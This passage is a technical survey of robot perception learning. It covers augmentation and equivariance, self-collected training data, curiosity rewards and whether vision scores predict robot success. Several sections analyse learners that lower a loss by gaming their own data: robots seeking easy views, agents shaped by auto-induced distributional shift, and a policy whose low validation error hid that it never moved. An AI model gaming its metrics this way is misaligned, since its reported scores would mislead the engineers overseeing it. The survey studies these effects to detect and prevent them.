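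*Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (2021) trains the encoder so that another network can predict which alteration was applied. The experiments suggest that sensitivity to an alteration may help where invariance to it hurts. In *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (2023), recolouring a photograph of a flower changed the results of an image search more with an equivariant encoder than with an invariant one. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) trains a network to predict how far an alteration should move the representation, and also trains an invariant part.

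This solves the fruit problem if the list of alterations includes a recolouring that turns unripe fruit into ripe fruit, because the encoder then has to tell the two apart. But someone still has to write the list. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists scaling, flipping and quarter turns. Its method still varies colour at random between the two copies, which trains the encoder to ignore colour.

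Keeping more information also gives up part of the benefit of invariance. Suppose the task is to name which of ten kinds of fruit is shown. A colour-blind encoder has ten groups to learn, while one that separates ripe from unripe has twenty. Dubois and Hashimoto's formula gives a worst-case error after 20 labelled examples of 12% for the first encoder and 36% for the second.

### Red balls and stove lights

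Recent work in robot learning supports recolouring training images. *ExoGS* (2026), which trains robots partly on synthetic images, reports that varying the colours improved performance more than varying the viewpoint or the objects' poses. *SimWeaver* (2026) calls image augmentation a prerequisite for moving a policy from simulation to a real robot. Its engineers measured how much colours differed between their cameras and chose the range of recolouring to match, which requires knowledge of the cameras but not of the task. The range was about 54 degrees either way on the colour circle, where red and yellow are 60 degrees apart. A range that suits the cameras could therefore still make it harder to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

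Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, show what can go wrong. They trained SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, to withstand coloured spotlights. During training they shifted the images to random hues but left the demonstrated actions unchanged. In one set of simulated tasks, the model succeeded 89.8% of the time in normal light, about as often as when trained without recolouring. It succeeded 93.2% of the time under a spotlight in which the original model never succeeded.

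But it also succeeded 90.5% of the time on greyscale images, because those tasks rarely depend on colour. When a real arm was instructed to pick up either a red or a blue ball, the original model succeeded 78.8% of the time and the recoloured one 48.8%. Excluding trials that failed for other reasons, the original model chose the right ball in 63 of 65 trials and the recoloured one in 39 of 76, which is about chance. Watanabe and colleagues had frozen SmolVLA's vision encoder, so the rest of the network learned to ignore colour, which a policy can evidently do even when its encoder still distinguishes colours.

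Varying brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness but not hue raised success to 95.0%, and to 88.8% under the spotlight. With a second model, the differences were within the margin of error, and it often picked the wrong colour even without augmentation. The fix works because the engineers knew that hue would matter. *RoboBERT* (2025) instead varies colour, on the assumption that edges, shapes and textures contain more of the information a task needs.

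Engineers can also recolour only part of the image. In *RoboMP-DINOv2*, Qi and Yang (2026) trained a robot in a simulated kitchen to take a pot off the stove if a light was green and to put butter in the pot if the light was red. They recoloured selected objects but not the light. The robot succeeded in 88% of trials with a green light and 71% with a red one, compared with 25% and 19% for a policy trained on fully recoloured images. The two policies also had different encoders, so recolouring accounts for only part of the gap. The comparison is better controlled in another task, pulling an object with a tool, where both policies used the same standard encoder. In tests with unfamiliar colours and added clutter, success was 0% when whole images had been recoloured and 34% when only selected objects had been. However, someone has to select the objects, and so has to decide which colours matter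 to the task.

Changes in position need a different approach, because if the cup moves in the image, the arm's movement should change too. *One Demo is Worth a Thousand Trajectories* (2026) points out that image augmentation alone can't adjust the robot's path, so it changes the camera view and the actions together. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) likewise transforms both images and actions. This keeps the cup's position relevant, but it assumes the task works the same way after the change. If the cup must go on the left-hand shelf, a mirrored demonstration teaches the robot to put it on the right-hand one.

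With separate heads and equivariant features, engineers can therefore postpone choosing what to ignore, but they still have to choose. They have to know before training which changes might matter, and the policy has to learn afterwards which of the retained features to use. One choice for the whole task is not always enough. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) notes that a shadow can be irrelevant at one moment of a task but show the robot how an object is lying at another.

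## Losses scored on self-collected data: robots that can choose easy views

Engineers decide what an encoder ignores when they choose augmentations, but a robot that moves can also keep things out of its input by not going where they are. In most of the comparisons so far, researchers trained every encoder on the same previously collected images. When a household robot learns from what it sees each day, its policy determines which views enter the loss.

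### Two ways to lower a loss

Write ℓ(f, v) for the loss of encoder f on view v, and d_π(v) for the share of its time that a robot with policy π spends looking at v. The robot records the loss

L(f, π) = Σᵥ d_π(v) ℓ(f, v)

Suppose there are two views, a bare corridor with a loss of 0.1 and a busy kitchen with a loss of 0.9. If the robot spends equal time in each, the average loss L is 0.5. If it spends 95% of its time in the corridor, L is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, which is 72% lower even though the encoder hasn't changed.

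When the encoder changes from f₀ to f₁ and the policy from π₀ to π₁, the change in the loss splits into two parts:

L(f₁, π₁) − L(f₀, π₀) = [L(f₁, π₀) − L(f₀, π₀)] + [L(f₁, π₁) − L(f₁, π₀)]

The first bracket is *learning*, where the views stay fixed and the encoder changes. The second is *selection*, where the encoder stays fixed and the views change. Suppose training also lowers the kitchen loss from 0.9 to 0.5.

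| | Equal visits | 95% in the corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old encoder | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| New encoder | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The robot's recorded loss falls by 0.38. Learning, measured on the old views, accounts for 0.20 of this fall, and selection accounts for the other 0.18. But if we measure learning on the new views, it accounts for only 0.02, because those views hardly include the kitchen. Computing the split requires running both encoders on both sets of views, so an ordinary training curve isn't enough.

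The recorded loss can even fall while the encoder gets worse. A network that trains mostly on corridors may forget what it learned about kitchens. If the corridor loss falls to 0.08 and the kitchen loss rises to 1.3, the robot records an average loss of only 0.14 because most of its views are of corridors. With equal visits to both, the loss would have risen from 0.5 to 0.69.

The same two parts appear in the gradient when one network both moves the robot and interprets its sensors. Schneider, de Farias and colleagues (2025), in *APPLE*, derive this for tasks such as identifying a digit by touch. For a single choice of view, and with θ for the network's parameters, the gradient of the loss is

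E[ ℓ ∇ log π_θ ] + E[ ∇ℓ ]

Descending along the first term makes low-loss choices more common, and descending along the second improves the predictions. The first term is harmless in this task because the loss compares the prediction with an external label. The robot can't swap the digit for an easier one, so it does best by touching the places that reveal which digit it is. If the target is the robot's own next image, however, the first term pushes the robot to look at a blank wall, because that image is easy to predict.

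### When the incentive acts

A robot that can lower its perception loss by choosing easy views won't necessarily learn to do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, examine the same question for a news recommender, which can improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does pick it up.

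They built two very simple tests. In one, a learner predicts two numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, so the best prediction is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its variance at the next step. So the learner can accept an extra squared error of about 0.25 now to make its next prediction easy. Ordinary gradient descent almost never did this, because it accounts only for a prediction's effect on the current error.

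The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often made the distorted prediction. The loss was the same, but copying the learners with the lowest loss favoured those that had made their own data easier.

In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The researchers trained it on the current reward alone, so it should always defect. Population-based training again often led to cooperation. Q-learning, which used no population, also led to cooperation in three of five runs, and the agents in those runs cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its moves is usually cooperating again when it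 receives the reward for its previous cooperation, and Q-learning wrongly credits that reward to the current move. A robot that learns which commands accompany a low loss could make a similar mistake, because its current view results from earlier commands.

Whether the household robot learns to seek easy views depends on what shapes its policy. If the policy trains only on vacuuming and gradient descent fits the encoder to whatever images result, the incentive to seek easy views exists but doesn't affect the policy. The robot may still drift towards the corridor because its charger is there, and the recorded loss will fall, but the robot doesn't go there because the loss is low. The incentive does affect the policy if the policy trains to lower the loss, if engineers run twenty robots and copy the software with the lowest loss to the others, or if they use that loss to tune how the robots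 explore.

In *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*, Kaplan and Oudeyer rewarded a simulated robot head for keeping its position stable, and it soon found the easy solution of not moving. When they rewarded it for keeping a moving light stable in its view, it learned to follow the light. This fits the observation in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that minimising surprise works best in unpredictable surroundings. The best-known objection to minimising surprise is that an agent could simply stay in a dark room.

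Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that each one leaves the easy conditions it has created to the next learner. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20% in places. It didn't work well in a simulated news service. Population-based training there raised accuracy faster but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more quickly. Rotating robots between houses would probably do little to stop them choosing easy views, since a robot can turn to face a wall in a second and get a low loss long before the next swap.

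### Rewarding the robot for hard views

If a policy that lowers the loss avoids the kitchen, one that raises it should go there. Du, Gan and Isola (2021), in *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence*, train the encoder to minimise the loss and the policy to maximise it:

max over π, min over f, of E[ Σₜ ℓ(f, oₜ) ]

The encoder's loss is based on matching altered copies of the same image, made by cropping, flipping and changing colour saturation. As the encoder improves on familiar images, they stop earning the policy reward, so the policy has to look for others.

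When the reward was simply the encoder's loss, the policy could maximise it by standing still. In a batch of identical images, the encoder cannot tell an image's correct match from the incorrect ones, so the loss stays high although there is nothing to learn. Du and colleagues therefore based the reward only on the part of the loss that compares two altered copies of the same image, and set it to 1 minus the copies' similarity. They still trained the encoder on the full loss.

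The robot spent 10 million steps moving through simulated scans of buildings, using only a colour camera. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained new policies to find the place shown in a photograph or an object of a given kind. The table gives each policy's score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for progress and a penalty for detours.

| How the encoder was trained | Find a place | Find an object |
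| --- | --- | --- |
| Together with the new policy, no pretraining | 0.173 | 0.037 |
| Matching game, random movement | 0.195 | 0.076 |
| Matching game, reward for rarely visited places | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Matching game, reward for hard views | 0.219 | 0.119 |
| A different loss (ATC), reward for hard views | 0.172 | 0.058 |
| Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 0.143 | 0.062 |

The three middle rows with the matching game differ only in how the robot collected its images. For finding a place, the gain over no pretraining was 0.022 with random movement and 0.046 with hard views, so the choice of views accounted for about half of the larger gain. For finding objects, seeking hard views beat seeking rarely visited places by only about one standard error. ATC, a method from work on video games, did much worse with images collected in the same way, so choosing good views was not enough by itself.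 All the policies navigated poorly, and even with the best encoder, only 5.8% of attempts to find a place and 4.0% of attempts to find an object succeeded.

The encoder carried over partly to real photographs. A linear classifier using its features told 59 kinds of room apart with 21.2% accuracy, compared with 9.2% for a network with random weights and 54.6% for one trained on ImageNet's labels.

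The robot that sought hard views had a clearly higher matching loss late in training than the robots that moved at random or sought rarely visited places. Ranking the three encoders by the loss on their own images would have put the best one last. This is good evidence that losses on self-collected data can't be used to rank encoders when the robots' policies differ, even if no policy seeks easy views.

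### The noisy television

The buildings in these experiments were still, but a real house contains things that nobody can learn to predict, and a robot rewarded for high loss has a reason to stay with them. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, study policies whose only reward is the error in predicting the next representation. With features from inverse dynamics, such an agent scored more points than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained this way discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that the method works well in games because designers tend to put novelty where they want players to go.

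A house has no such designer. Suppose a television switches to one of 32 channels at random whenever the robot presses a button. Even under a perfect model of the television, each press produces log₂ 32 = 5 bits of surprise. A new room may produce far more at first, but after a few visits it produces less than the television.

Burda and colleagues tested the effect of such a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward only on reaching it. In the maze without a television, the agent never found the goal unless it was given curiosity, in which case it typically learned to get there every time. Adding the television and an action for changing its channel made learning drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after a long time.

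Performance in the test fell with both random features and inverse-dynamics features. Inverse dynamics drops what the robot can't affect, but a change of channel reveals that the robot pressed the button, so training encourages the encoder to tell the channels apart. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this remote-control problem as a known weakness of inverse dynamics.

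A different encoder might remove the robot's attraction to random pictures. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) argues that if training pulls the representations of neighbouring frames together, all the random pictures will converge to one average representation, which is easy to predict. This is plausible, but the same training would also weaken the representation of a child running through the room.

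### Rewarding improvement

Engineers can reward a fall in the loss, known as *learning progress*, rather than a low or a high loss. A robot should then leave the corridor, where it has nothing left to learn, and also the television, where there was never anything to learn. The idea dates to 1991, soon after noise caused problems for the first curious agents.

Kaplan and Oudeyer tried it on a simulated AIBO before moving to the real robot dog. The robot perceived only the position of the brightest point in its image and the position of its head. They defined predictability P(t) as 1 minus the error in predicting the current readings, and rewarded increases:

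r(t) = max(0, P(t) − P(t − 1))

In the simulation, predictability quickly reached a high level, and the head gradually explored its range of movement.

However, this formula compares two successive moments, and the robot may be looking at different things in each. If the error is 0.9 in the kitchen and 0.1 in the corridor, moving from the kitchen to the corridor raises P from 0.1 to 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.8. Moving back gives a reward of 0, because the reward can't be negative. A robot that goes back and forth averages 0.4 per step without learning anything. Kaplan and Oudeyer attribute the small oscillations in their predictability curve to the exploration of new movements, but alternating between easy and hard situations would produce oscillations too.

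The repair is to compare two versions of the model on the same view:

progress(v) = ℓ(f_old, v) − ℓ(f_new, v)

This is the learning part of the split for a single view. The robot is no longer rewarded for moving to an easier view, and it gets no reward on average for watching random static, because neither version of the model can predict the static.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a version of this rule in which a second network estimates the old model's error from stored examples. They prove that comparing against a single old model is unreliable, because its error may be low by chance, making the reward negative even though the new model has learned something. Averaging over possible old models avoids this, at least under their assumptions about the noise.

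One test of the rule used a car that has to build up speed in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random readings. The table shows the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that the agents visited.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
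| Distance from earlier states (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced exploration the least for learning progress, but without noise, learning progress explored less than the other three methods. Even with noise, its lead over model disagreement was small compared with the standard deviation of 14.6 points across its five runs. The evidence is clearer in a 3D maze with 2,176 places, where learning progress covered the most ground both when a wall showed static and when a random photograph replaced the image whenever the agent stood idle. Earlier, *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that one-step learning progress and plain surprise both led to efficient exploration, and described plain surprise as robust. The case for learning progress therefore rests mainly on environments with a lot of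 noise.

Learning progress can also fail as an objective when it is estimated perfectly. If the kitchen is too complicated for the encoder to improve on in a short visit, the robot gets no more reward there than from static, and it may leave before learning begins. If the network forgets the kitchen while training in the study, the robot can be rewarded for the same progress again when it returns, because the objective has no penalty for forgetting. Like epiplexity, learning progress can also favour intricate wallpaper over a child in a doorway.

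### What recent studies measured

Robot studies from 2025 and 2026 do not seem to have measured how much of a falling perception loss comes from a policy that seeks easier views. The closest is *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which compares three DreamerV3 agents on 31 simulated tasks. One agent collected its own data. The other two trained only on that agent's data, one with all of it available from the start and one with the same batches in the same order as the first agent. The researchers then scored each world model on the views that its own policy produced.

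In a small maze, the agent that had collected the data had a consistently low loss, and only that agent reached the goal. The places along its route had been visited a median of 650 times during training, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the other two agents' routes. Those two agents had much higher losses in unfamiliar places. Since all three had learned from the same experience, much of the gap in loss probably comes from where they went. But the agents weren't trained to seek easy views, because their policies trained on task reward. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of route selection, which would require scoring each world model on the other agents' routes.

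*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that design, though it uses labelled still images instead of a robot. Its network receives each image as a series of glimpses that are sharp only in the centre. The paper compares networks trained with learned glimpses and with random ones, and also tests a network trained with random glimpses on the learned ones. That network still did worse than the one trained with learned glimpses, so part of the benefit was in the network itself and not just in better views at test time. Testing a robot's encoders on each other's views in the same way would measure easy-view selection.

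One recent robot has a stated objective that favours easy views and a reward that doesn't. Chen, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, describe choosing actions to minimise prediction error, which a robot could do by facing a bare wall. But the reward that trains its movements is

r = −‖c − u‖

where c is the centre of the image and u is the place where the prediction error is highest. The robot therefore turns towards what it predicts worst, such as a person walking past. The reward depends on where the error peaks and not on its size, so a wall whose worst-predicted patch is in the centre would still earn the maximum. A survey, *Active Visual Perception* (2025), warns more generally that learned viewing policies may exploit the reward structure of the environment they trained in.

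### Choosing the views that count

The simplest safeguard is to score every encoder on a fixed test set of views. The selection part is then zero by construction, and the robot that retreats to the corridor keeps its loss of 0.5. But someone has to decide what share of the test views show kitchens, and that choice can change which encoder scores better. If encoder A has a loss of 0.05 in the corridor and 0.60 in the kitchen, and encoder B has 0.10 and 0.30, then B is better on an equal mix of the two, at 0.20 against 0.33. If 95% of the test images show corridors, A is better, at 0.08 against 0.11. A test set made from the robot's first week of images gives more weight to the places the robot happened to go.

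Engineers can also leave data collection to a separate policy that never receives the loss. According to *PlayWorld* (2026), a robot would in principle ideally seek out the transitions that most reduce the world model's uncertainty, but such a reward can be unstable on a real robot and drift in ways that complicate safety. The robot in *PlayWorld* instead varies its behaviour while staying close to what its existing policy would do. This removes the incentive to choose easy views, provided nobody later picks the collection policy with the lowest loss. It also assumes that behaviour close to the existing policy will reach the views that matter.

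*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) uses the task to guide part of the data collection. After gathering varied data, the researchers train policies in the world model, look for those that get high rewards by exploiting its errors, and run them on the real robot to collect images where the model was wrong. They did this seven times with a humanoid robot. The method finds errors that matter to the task, so it needs a reward, and it may miss errors that no policy has yet exploited.

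A coverage requirement keeps the policy free but limits how far it can favour one place. If the robot must spend at least a quarter of its time in the kitchen, selection can lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.3 but no further. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, build coverage into the reward for collecting data:

r = log q(a|s, s′) − log β(a|s) + log ρ(s) − log d(s)

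The first two terms reward transitions whose outcome reveals which action the robot took. The last two reward states that are rarer in the existing data, d, than in a reference distribution, ρ. If the data are 95% corridor and 5% kitchen, and ρ weights the two equally, the last two terms add up to about −0.6 for the corridor and +2.3 for the kitchen.

The method can save a lot of data. In simulated manipulation, a world model trained on 3,000 demonstrations and 500 episodes collected this way predicted the effect of commands on the robot's hand as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes. But ρ is supposed to describe the states in which the robot will later need its model, and engineers usually don't know those states in advance. When they don't, Bateman and colleagues make ρ uniform over the chosen state space, which they say works reasonably well.

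Uniform coverage still depends on what is counted. A robot that spends equal time in each room gives a pantry as much weight as the kitchen, while one that spends equal time on each square metre gives very little weight to a doorway where a child might stand. A robot can also visit every square metre while facing only walls. Du and colleagues found that a robot rewarded for going to rarely visited places covered about as much floor as one that sought hard views, but they judged the first robot's images less interesting because of their black backgrounds.

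## Vision scores and robot success: how well general measures predict control

Testing encoders on the same set of views makes their scores comparable, but the encoder with the best score may still not lead to the best robot performance. The counterexamples so far show that a general measure of perception can fail, but they don't show how often. A measure that is usually right would still help engineers choose among twenty ready-made encoders, because the alternative is to train a policy on each one and run it many times.

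### Twenty encoders and one policy design

*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang et al., 2026) paired each of 20 pretrained encoders with the same kind of policy, which learned from demonstrations. It used two sets of 12 simulated tasks. In RoboCasa, a humanoid moves objects between trays, plates, drawers and cabinets. In RoboTwin, two arms use tools, hand over blocks and open laptops under randomized clutter and lighting. In the main comparison, the encoder stayed frozen, one policy learned all 12 tasks in a set, and each success rate came from 1,800 attempts.

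They then checked whether published vision scores predicted these success rates. The best-known score measures how accurately a linear probe names the object in ImageNet photographs. Across nine encoders with comparable published scores, its rank correlation with success was 0.07 on RoboCasa and 0.38 on RoboTwin, where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Nine other scores, for skills such as estimating depth or matching points between two views, did no better. With only nine encoders, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link is still possible.

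DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled photographs, and its successor DINOv3 from about 1.7 billion. At matched network sizes, DINOv3 scores 1.65 to 6.37 points higher at labelling every pixel of a scene and 1.9 to 2.9 points higher at matching points between views. But robot policies that used DINOv3 succeeded less often than those that used DINOv2, by 1.06 to 8.56 percentage points on RoboCasa and 18.94 to 22.33 on RoboTwin. The smallest of these gaps could be chance, since retraining the DINOv2 policy with other random seeds moved its RoboCasa success between 28.2% and 32.3%. The RoboTwin gaps are far too large to explain that way. On a real two-armed robot, policies succeeded in 49.7% of trials with DINOv2 and 41.0% with DINOv3, over 300 trials per encoder across three tasks.

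DINOv3 may well contain the information the policy needs, but in a form the policy can't easily use. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders together with the policy, DINOv3's success on RoboTwin rose from 30.4% to 48.6%, close to DINOv2's 51.6%. A finer image grid helped much less. How the policy uses an encoder's output can also matter more than the choice of encoder. These policies receive a separate list of numbers for each small patch of the image, and replacing those lists with their average cut DINOv2's success on RoboCasa from 32.3% to 9.9%.

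No single score could have predicted both sets of results perfectly, because the two sets rank the 20 encoders differently. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.43, so a fixed score per encoder can have a rank correlation of at most √((1 + 0.43)/2) ≈ 0.85 with both. For example, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches of photographs (MAE) beat one trained to predict hidden representations (V-JEPA 2.1) by 25.3% to 18.7% on RoboCasa, but lost by 26.7% to 39.6% on RoboTwin. This shows how much the ranking depends on the tasks, though it isn't a clean test of reconstruction against prediction because the two encoders also differ in their training data.

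### Feature diversity before and after fine-tuning

Some measures need only the robot's images. One of them, the *participation ratio*, counts the directions in which a representation varies. If λₖ is the variance along direction k, it is

(Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

This measure is 6 if the variance is spread equally across six directions and 1 if it all lies along one. Penalties against collapse tend to raise it, but its correlation with the success of frozen encoders was between −0.05 and +0.13.

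*Norm-histogram entropy* did better. It treats each patch's list of numbers as a vector, sorts the vectors' lengths into 30 bins, and is highest when the lengths are spread evenly across the bins. Its correlation with success was 0.66 on RoboCasa when each task had its own policy, 0.42 when the tasks shared one, and 0.26 on RoboTwin. None of these correlations was significant after correcting for the number of measures tested.

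Fine-tuning removed most of these measures' predictive value. On RoboTwin, it raised success for all five encoders that Liang and colleagues adapted. The encoders' participation ratios narrowed from a range of 3.15 to 23.62 to a range of 5.67 to 7.04, although success still ranged from 44% to 76%. A version of norm entropy that follows each patch through a video fell for four of the five encoders while their success rose. For the original version, ranking the encoders by entropy increase exactly reversed their ranking by success gain, but with 26 measures and only five encoders, one such pattern could easily be chance.

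The likely reason is that fine-tuning rewards accurate actions, not variety. In a frozen encoder, variety may raise the chance that the representation contains the information a policy needs. Once the encoder can adapt, fine-tuning can strengthen that information and weaken the rest. Variety can also be useless from the start. For example, adding six directions of camera noise to six equally strong useful directions doubles an encoder's participation ratio from 6 to 12 without helping the policy.

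The strongest predictor on RoboTwin was an inverse-dynamics probe, which reads two frames 16 steps apart and predicts the commanded movement. Across the 17 vision encoders, its error correlated with success at −0.75 on RoboTwin (lower error went with higher success) but only −0.47 on RoboCasa. Choosing encoders by this error was also unreliable. On RoboTwin, the five encoders with the lowest error included one whose success rate was within half a point of the best. On RoboCasa with separate policies, however, the best of the five selected encoders reached 32.6%, below the 36.3% expected from the best of five picked at random and the 43.2% reached by the best encoder overall.

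### Predicting the simulator's state

*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* tests a broader measure: how well simple models can recover the true state of a simulated scene from an encoder's output. The simulator provides the true position, orientation, size and material of each object, along with the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the pose of its gripper. One linear layer predicts each object's state from the part of the image inside a box around the object, and another predicts the rest from the whole image. The researchers rescaled each result so that the worst encoder got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the rescaled results.

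The researchers compared nine encoders in four settings: 50 tasks in MetaWorld, 24 in RoboCasa, and ten in SimplerEnv, which imitates two real robots. They trained a policy on each frozen encoder with 50 demonstrations per task and ran it 100 times per task. The table shows the Pearson correlation of each measure with policy success.

| Measure | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX | Average |
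| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State prediction | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Success of a policy trained on five demonstrations per task | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Separating objects from background | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

State prediction is the only measure here that works in every setting. It is also fast, taking about 4 minutes for a small encoder in MetaWorld, where training and testing a full policy takes about 30 hours. However, with only nine encoders, the correlations are very uncertain. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value between about 0.05 and 0.93. The case for state prediction depends on the agreement between the four settings, which are not independent tests because they share the same encoders.

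For the real-robot check, the researchers rebuilt two of the WidowX tasks, putting a carrot on a plate and stacking cubes, with a different arm. They trained on 100 demonstrations per task and measured success over 100 attempts. Scores computed in simulation correlated at 0.71 with real success. When they instead estimated the states from real images with an object detector, the correlation was 0.53. Both figures are encouraging, but neither is statistically significant, because with only five encoders a correlation must exceed about 0.88.

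HIVE-Bench offers a partial cross-check. The error in reading the robot's joint positions had a rank correlation with success of −0.39 on RoboCasa and −0.62 on RoboTwin. For the task object's position on RoboTwin, the correlation was −0.54 among vision encoders, but −0.05 when three large vision-language models, which had the highest success rates, were included. Fine-tuning raised success on RoboTwin for all five adapted encoders but made the object's position harder to read in four of them. Liang and colleagues didn't compute the full state score, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but control can evidently improve without the scene becoming easier for a probe to read.

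### Who chose the state variables

The researchers call their state task-agnostic because they use whatever variables the simulator exposes. But the people who built the simulator decided what it contains, and they built it for certain tasks. The state also covers only foreground objects, leaves out speeds, and represents each object's shape as a box. In a simulated kitchen, an encoder would score higher for locating the cup, but not for detecting a child in the doorway unless the simulation included one.

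The measure needs labels, though not a reward, so it isn't a task-agnostic objective in the sense used here. The boxes around objects also provide some information about where to look.

The score also depends on how the variables are weighted. Equal weighting overrated one encoder, MAE, in the WidowX setting, where it was best at predicting the objects' positions and shapes but poor at the variables that mattered more for success. The researchers also searched for the combination of variables that best predicted success. In MetaWorld, using only orientation and joint angles raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.87. In RoboCasa, using only position and shape raised it from 0.76 to 0.85. Seven groups of variables allow 127 combinations, so a search over them would find some improvement by luck. Still, if a variable's usefulness depends on the task, the best combination should differ between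 MetaWorld and RoboCasa, as it did.

### World models that don't notice failure

A robot can represent the present scene accurately and still be wrong about what its actions will do. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on released world models that predict the outcome of a robot's movements. They altered successful demonstrations part-way, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and then ran the altered movements to see which actually failed.

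The world model scores a planned movement by its predicted success. In one set of simulated tasks, 484 altered movement sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded. The model scored 79% of the failures above 0.5. The average score was 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for their successful counterparts. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance.

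Most of the failures began from demonstrations that the model had trained on. Of the 53 that didn't, only 26% had high values. Those 53 came from three demonstrations, so the difference may be due to the tasks, but the model may also have recognised familiar scenes and predicted the ending it had seen before.

The researchers found the same problem in a video-prediction model tested on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. After they adapted the model to the scene using successful demonstrations, 65 of its 71 predictions for failed movements were closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. In one example, the gripper dropped the cup, but the predicted video showed the gripper still holding it. This distance measure exaggerates the problem somewhat. For 15 other failures, it classed 13 predictions as successes, while a majority of three human raters classed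 8 as successes.

A short argument shows why ordinary training can permit this. Let f(x, a) be the predicted outcome of action a in situation x, and suppose the data contain only one action, π(x), for each situation. Define a second predictor that ignores the action:

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

On every recorded example, h gives the same answer as f, so the two have the same loss. If every recorded grasp of a teacup is firm, the loss doesn't penalise a model for predicting that the cup stays steady however it is gripped. With such data, a model can ignore actions without increasing its loss, though it won't necessarily do so. The guarantee for forward information avoids this problem because it requires data on every action in every state.

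Adding data with several actions from the same starting point reduced the share of failures with high values. After Xu and colleagues added 242 failures and 580 successes made by altering demonstrations, the share fell to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. Training more often on the failures already in the original data left it at 78%.

A low share of overrated failures can also be misleading. On another set of tasks, the released model gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but its values still didn't separate successes from failures, because it also gave low values to 99.7% of successes.

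### The policy that never moved

Engineers who train a policy to imitate people usually check it offline by measuring its error on demonstrations kept out of training. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared this error with the results of 930 attempts by a low-cost arm to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The attempts tested 82 policies of four types, each trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. This error measures a whole policy, but any score computed from recordings could have the same weakness.

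Within each type, policies with lower error tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations between error and success from −0.23 to −0.88. But the number of training demonstrations alone would produce almost the same correlations, because more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success. Among policies of the same type trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict which would succeed more often.

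Prediction error was a worse guide to success when comparing different kinds of model. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success rate across five kinds was +0.90, so kinds with lower error tended to succeed less often. The kind with the lowest error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Part of this reversal is an artefact, because Cowling scored some policies on predictions further into the future than others, which makes their errors larger.

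The rest comes from the arm never leaving its resting position, which happened in 96% of the Diffusion Policy attempts. The held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the person in them always moves eventually. They also begin with a short pause, during which holding still is correct, so a policy that never starts gets a low error on those frames. Removing the pauses from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70, although the measured error got slightly worse. The error comparison is loose because the shortened test recordings contain different frames.

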